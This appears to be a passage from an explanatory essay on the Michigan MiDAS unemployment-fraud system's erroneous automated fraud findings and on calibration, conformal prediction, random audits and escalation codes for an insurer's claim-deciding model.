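MiDAS followed written rules and was not a trained model. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system used "logic trees" that the agency had written. MITRE's *Turning Lemons into Reflux* nevertheless lists it among AI failures. MiDAS calculated no confidence and had no threshold, so it is evidence about automation that cannot signal uncertainty, not about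 overconfident models.

When employers' wage records didn't match a person's claims, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to respond online or 14 on paper. If the person didn't respond, the system recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also indicated that any false information was unintentional. The court found that MiDAS had no programming to determine intent. After a fraud finding, MiDAS demanded repayment and a penalty, seized tax refunds and took money from wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who said she had not seen her questionnaire, received a bill for $34,475, of which $28,380 was the penalty.

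The system also issued findings without all the relevant records. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a *Detroit Free Press* investigation, reports that some data from the agency's old mainframe never reached MiDAS. In one case, a judge reversed a fraud finding because the system couldn't read a form the claimant had faxed. The agency would neither confirm nor deny having a problem importing data.

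A flawed rule may have done more damage than the missing records. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged claimants' wages over the whole quarter. Someone who earned 6,500 dollars in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, therefore appeared to earn 500 dollars a week while claiming. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of one batch of reversals to this averaging and 7.5% to information that reached the agency after its decision. That batch contained only cases with some staff involvement, so the proportions may differ for fully automatic ones.

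The well-known 93% figure comes from a partial review. Bridge Michigan reports that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had checked 22,427 of 53,633 cases and confirmed fraud in 1,462, just under 7%. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the final review reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of another 22,589 that an investigator had handled. These percentages imply about 44,000 reversed findings, but some people had more than one, and the agency didn't say how many people were affected. It said that in most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud.

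People outside the automated process gave warnings. By spring 2014, judges hearing appeals were throwing out findings and naming MiDAS as the cause. In a later opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recorded testimony from an agency lawyer, one of the defendants, who had unsuccessfully advised against the fraud rules. The agency did not switch off automatic fraud decisions until August 2015, after staff told its director that the system was finding fraud too often.

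### Whether reviewers catch confident errors

The 44% reversal rate casts doubt on whether adding a person is enough. Investigators had worked on those 22,589 cases, yet the agency later withdrew thousands of the findings. The rate is lower than 85%, which suggests that the investigators helped, although their cases may have been different from the start.

Part of the explanation is that staff applied the same logic trees as the computer, so they would usually repeat the errors those rules produced. Many of the reversals also resulted from the federal government's later decision to disallow wage averaging, so investigators couldn't have been expected to catch those errors under the rules they had.

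Workplace procedures can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with a model. CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review. But under CSG's plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the system. At the insurer, such a rule would make approving the model's decisions the easiest way to clear a pile of claims.

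Michigan's staff didn't see a confidence figure, so the case can't show how reviewers respond to "97% certain". Steyvers and colleagues found that readers in their study could barely tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. The insurer's clerks would have the claim file and the policy, which should help, but only if they read both before looking at the model's decision.

### Temperature scaling

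Developers can correct overconfidence without retraining the model. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017, divides a model's scores by a number $T$ before softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases held back from training. If the scores for "pay" and "refuse" are 4 and 0, the model's confidence in "pay" is 98.2%. With $T = 2$ it drops to 88.1%, so a claim that would have passed a 95% threshold now goes to a clerk.

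With two options, this temperature scaling has the same effect as keeping the original confidence and raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.997. The model's answers don't change, and neither does the order of claims from most to least certain. Temperature scaling therefore can't separate a confident wrong answer from a right one with the same score, because it lowers both equally. A single $T$ also corrects only the average confidence, so one type of claim can remain overconfident while another becomes underconfident.

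The result of temperature scaling depends on the labels used to choose $T$. If those labels came from the insurer's two offices, the postcode model would already look calibrated and $T$ would stay close to 1.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose head office confirms the right decision for 999 randomly chosen past claims. For each one, the insurer calculates how much probability the model failed to give to the right answer $y_i$:

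$$s_i = 1 - \hat{p}(y_i)$$

It sorts these values and sets $q$ to the 950th smallest. For a new claim, the system keeps every answer $y$ for which $1 - \hat{p}(y) \le q$. If $q$ is 0.62, it keeps any answer with a probability of at least 0.38. When the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.97, the system keeps only that answer and pays the claim. When the probability of "pay" is 0.55, the system keeps both answers and a clerk decides.

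The right answer will be among those kept at least 95% of the time if the new claim comes from the same population as the other 999. In that case, its value is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has at least a 950 in 1,000 chance of being no higher than $q$. This guarantee holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will keep both answers more often.

But 95% is an average over all claims, including those that go to clerks. When the system keeps both answers, the right one is always among them, so every failure occurs on a claim the system decides alone. If it decides 60% of claims and fails on 5% of the total, its error rate on the claims it decides is $5/60 \approx 8.3\%$. At the insurer's prices, that is above the break-even rate of 5%.

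The guarantee also depends on new claims resembling the old ones. It wouldn't cover the first leaks in holiday homes, and a storm or a change in the policy could invalidate it without any visible sign. If the 999 answers came from clerks' decisions, the guarantee would only cover agreement with the clerks.

### Random audits

The most direct way to find errors above the threshold is to review a random sample of accepted decisions. If 24.8% of them are wrong, as with the post-trained Mistral-7B, a sample of 20 has a 99.7% chance of including at least one error. Showing that the error rate is low takes a larger sample, because the insurer must check 59 decisions and find no errors to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%.

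Auditing a sample of 500 would cost £10,000. If the true error rate were 3.9%, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points, slightly too wide to be sure the rate was below 5%. If the rate were 24.8%, the margin would be about 3.8 points, and the insurer would learn that it was losing hundreds of thousands of pounds.

Random samples can miss small groups. If 10 of 5,499 accepted claims involve a new kind of pipe, an audit of 1% has about a one-in-ten chance of including any of them. The insurer could check more claims involving new products, or more refusals than payments if wrong refusals do more harm.

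The auditors should decide each claim from the policy without seeing the model's answer, because they may otherwise adopt it, as participants did in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. They also need a correct reading of the policy, since southern clerks would approve the southern refusals. Michigan's review of past cases was in effect an audit of accepted decisions, but it came after the state had already taken people's wages and tax refunds.

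### A code for conflicting records

Most of these fixes express doubt as a number, but the clerk can't tell from a number what to do about it. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, agents could return "yes", "no", or one of two indeterminate verdicts, one for a lack of data and the other for medical ambiguity. A hospital could respond to the first by looking for the missing test result and to the second by asking a specialist.

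The insurer could add a code for "records conflict". For each new claim, software would find similar past claims and compare their decisions. If those decisions differed, the claim would go to head office whatever the model's confidence. The software would have to ignore postcodes when judging similarity, or it would match southern claims only with other southern claims and find no conflict. Someone would therefore have to decide in advance which differences between claims justify different decisions.

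A single ruling could then settle all 10,000 leak claims, while reviewing them one by one would cost £200,000. The code wouldn't catch an error that both offices shared, because their records would agree. The code could also become a way to avoid difficult decisions, so the insurer would need to check a sample of the claims that received it. In Michigan, staff who saw a code for "no reply received" would have known to try another address or phone the employer, but under the agency's rules a missing reply led to a finding of fraud.
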